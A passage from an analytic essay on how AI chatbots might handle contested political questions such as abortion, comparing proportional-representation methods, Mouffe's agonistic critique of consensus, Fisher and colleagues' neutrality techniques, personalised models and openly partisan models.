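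Nobody has to name the groups in advance, and Aziz and colleagues prove that a suitable set of positions always exists. Their algorithm first gives each person a weight of 1. It then gradually widens a circle around every possible position until one of the circles contains people with a total weight of $n/k$, or 250 in the example. It selects that position, deducts 250 from the weight of the people inside the circle, and continues until it has filled all the places. Standard clustering methods, which try to keep people close to their nearest position overall, don't give this guarantee. They can give two places to one scattered group and make two close-knit groups share one, even if each group has a third of the people.

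Now suppose that 300 of the 1,000 want abortion legal in all cases, 300 want it legal in most, 250 want it illegal in most and 150 want it illegal in all. With room for four positions, the three larger groups each earn a place, but the 150 who want a complete ban don't. The fourth place may go to them under the definition, but it doesn't have to. If the four opinions are equally spaced along a line, the algorithm gives that place to a second version of one of the two middle positions. The 150 earn a place only when there is room for seven positions, which lowers the threshold to 143 people. A 150-word answer would then have about 21 words for each position.

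Combining this method, which counts people, with equal approval, which counts sides, can make a group's influence change abruptly. If 800 of 1,000 people support the carbon tax and 200 oppose it, four places would mean three for the supporters and no guaranteed place for the opponents. If 50 supporters changed their minds, there would be 250 opponents, enough to earn a place. A developer who then required equal approval from both sides would give those 250 people the same weight as the remaining 750. A small change in the number of places can have the same effect.

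An advantage of the threshold is that it excludes viewpoints held by only one person, which the OvertonScore study sometimes counted. But the developer has to choose the number of places and the measure of distance. A measure based on attitudes to abortion would produce different groups from one based on attitudes to politics in general, and users would find it hard to tell which the developer had used.

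### Conflict that a consensus can hide

In *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism* (2000), the political theorist Chantal Mouffe objects to consensus as an aim. In the aggregative view of democracy, which she associates with the economists Joseph Schumpeter and Anthony Downs, people have fixed interests, and politics combines them through voting and bargaining. Deliberative democrats such as Rawls and Habermas reply that free and equal citizens can reason their way to an agreement with moral weight. Mouffe agrees with them that the aggregative view is impoverished, but thinks both views neglect passion and people's attachment to groups. She argues that political antagonism is permanent and that no rational consensus can include everyone.

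Bridging rules are open to both parts of this criticism because they aggregate ratings to find agreement. The criticism is most damaging to compromise policies. If a chatbot presents a 15-week abortion limit as the sensible middle, it implies that people who want a ban or no limit are outside reasonable debate, although choosing 15 weeks is as political as choosing 6 or 24. Presenting the median opinion as common sense has the same problem.

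A balanced answer at least shows that there is a conflict, but it may describe the conflict in a way that those involved don't recognise. Someone who believes that abortion is killing, for example, doesn't think he is weighing one benefit against another. PARETO's balanced answers ended with a sentence or two on trade-offs. Across all types of answer, some participants who strongly disliked what they read complained that cost-benefit analysis of a moral problem felt dehumanising.

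Some evidence suggests that models make people's own writing less partisan. Gârbacea cites a 2026 study by Abdulhai and colleagues in which the number of essays that stayed neutral on contested questions rose by nearly 70% after prolonged use of a model. Gârbacea takes this as a sign that training on combined preferences suppresses diverse viewpoints, but the increase could also have other causes, such as the developer instructing the model not to take sides. If the effect is real and widespread, it fits Mouffe's concern, since the users presumably had opinions before they asked for help.

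In Electra's *Agonistic Democracy and Populism*, Mouffe grants that democracy needs a consensus on its basic values and the institutions that embody them, but insists that citizens must also be able to choose between "real alternatives". Her theory is mainly about parties and citizens, and a reference source can describe the alternatives without trying to mobilise anyone. A balanced answer could therefore meet her demand if it presents each position in its strongest form. Training for approval could weaken such an answer, because each side is most likely to mark down the sharpest statement of the other's case.

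### Neutrality as a matter of degree

Even if every kind of centre carries somebody's values, developers may still have reason to pursue neutrality. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) agree that no model can be fully neutral but argue that developers should still try to come close. They take from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree.

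They give several reasons why complete neutrality is impossible. A moderate view is itself a political position. Saying nothing favours whichever side is already stronger. The ideal of neutrality depends on particular values, such as tolerance and civility. Nobody can reliably check whether an answer is neutral, because its consequences are uncertain and its maker's intentions are hidden. Training data and raters also have biases, and a model that is neutral on average can still give a slanted answer.

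These reasons don't all apply to an answer that both sides accept as fair. The point about moderate views counts against compromise policies and median opinions, but a text can describe two positions without adopting a third. Approval scores measure how people receive an answer, so they avoid the problem of checking consequences and intentions. The point about tolerance does apply, because a person who thinks it wrong to give abortion a respectful hearing will reject the whole format, and a developer can't accommodate him without abandoning it. Still, a commitment to giving both sides a respectful hearing is much narrower than a position on abortion, and Fisher and colleagues concede that some specific forms of neutrality may be possible for people who accept such values.

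They then propose eight ways to approximate neutrality and judge each by its usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and respect for the user's control. The table shows which of these qualities they think each technique gives up.

| Technique | What it involves | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | Usefulness, user's control |
| Avoidance | The model gives related facts without answering | Clarity, user's control |
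| Reasonable pluralism | The model presents all reasonable views | Safety, clarity |
| Output transparency | The model takes a side and labels the answer as slanted | Safety, fairness |
| Uniform neutrality | The model treats all users and comparable subjects alike | User's control |
| Reflective neutrality | The model adopts the user's own slant | Safety, fairness |
| System transparency | The developer publishes the model's known slants | Safety, fairness |
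| Neutrality through diversity | Users choose among models with different slants | Safety, clarity |

Uniform neutrality appears to be the best of these, but only because it requires so little. A model that gave every user the case for banning abortion would meet the standard, since it would treat everyone alike. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that a uniformly neutral model's individual answers can still be biased, so a developer would need to combine uniform neutrality with another approach, such as reasonable pluralism.

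They also tested how often models used these techniques. GPT-4o gave several viewpoints in 99.3% of its answers to political opinion questions, while the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 took a side without saying so in about 21%. The models are old now. GPT-4o classified the answers, and when two people checked a small sample, the agreement rate was 75%.

The researchers based their questions about human rights on the United Nations' 1948 declaration. They decided themselves that a model should answer these questions directly, and they counted it as a departure from the ideal when Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave several viewpoints, which it did 69% of the time. Most readers would probably agree that a model needn't present the case for slavery, but abortion is harder because each side describes its own position as a defence of human rights.

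### What the alternatives give up

A personalised model would follow each user's preferences instead of a common centre. Gârbacea gives the example of a pool where 60% of raters prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful qualifications. A model trained on the average will be direct with everybody, whereas a personalised model can satisfy both groups. Gârbacea argues that nobody need be worse off. Such adaptation has produced gains of 15–30% on LaMP, a benchmark for personalised language models.

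This argument is convincing for style but much less so for politics. I'm not affected by the length of the sentences a stranger's chatbot writes, but if it tells him only one side of the abortion debate, that may affect how he votes, and that affects me. Gârbacea makes a similar distinction and proposes "bounded personalization", under which models could freely adapt their tone and level of detail, would need safeguards when adapting on value-laden topics, and could never adapt their facts. So the position paper doesn't recommend a model that just agrees with its user about abortion, and it lists the dangers of such a model at length. Users might hear only what they already believe or become stuck in their current values, or the company might gradually shift their preferences. A system could also infer someone's politics from apparently harmless habits, such as how he likes answers phrased.

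People would seem to gain little from answers that agree with them, since raters approved of PARETO's balanced answers only slightly less on average. But opponents would no longer share a source, which is the main thing that Stray and colleagues want neutrality to protect.

An answer that surveys many views keeps the common source and represents more people than a two-sided one. It is also longer and somewhat less clear, and Fisher and colleagues warn that readers may get lost. It also needs a test for which views are reasonable, a term Rawls deliberately left vague. A test based on how many people hold a view, such as 250 in 1,000, is easier to apply consistently than one based on merit, but it can admit a false claim that many people believe, creating false balance.

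The remaining option is to offer several openly partisan models and let people choose. Hall, who worked on the perceived-slant study, describes a precedent in *AI's Political Architecture*. In 1870, almost 90% of the American urban daily newspapers that covered politics advertised their connection to a party. From 1949 to 1987, the Fairness Doctrine required American broadcasters to present contrasting views on controversial issues, partly because broadcast frequencies were limited. The same reasoning suggests that balance matters more if most people use two or three models than if they can easily choose among fifty.

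Partisan models would come closest to giving people the real alternatives Mouffe calls for, and nobody would mistake one for a neutral authority. But people on opposite sides would no longer share a source. Partisan models would also bundle opinions, which would suit few of the many people who hold liberal views on some issues and conservative views on others. Each model would still need its own centre, because people on the same side disagree too. The developer of a conservative model, for example, would have to decide whether it should allow exceptions to an abortion ban.

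Such a market would also need more varied models than now exist. People in Hall's study saw nearly all models as left-leaning, and in late summer 2025 they placed Grok furthest to the left, although its owner, Elon Musk, had complained about "woke" AI. Even the model from the right-wing network Gab often gave only left-leaning arguments in the Washington Post's test. A company that wants a conservative model apparently can't count on getting one. Demand is also uncertain, because Hall found that people preferred neutral answers to ones that matched their party.

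People who do want to choose would need to know what they are choosing. Fisher and colleagues suggest a "political nutrition label" that would list a model's slants on different kinds of issue and describe the people whose feedback trained it, with separate versions for different countries. The label would also be useful for a balanced model, because users could see whose approval the developer had measured.

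None of these alternatives removes the need for a default answer. A personalised model has no information about a new user, and someone who has never considered which partisan model to use will probably use whichever one came with their phone. If they ask it about abortion, the answer will depend on a choice somebody else made.
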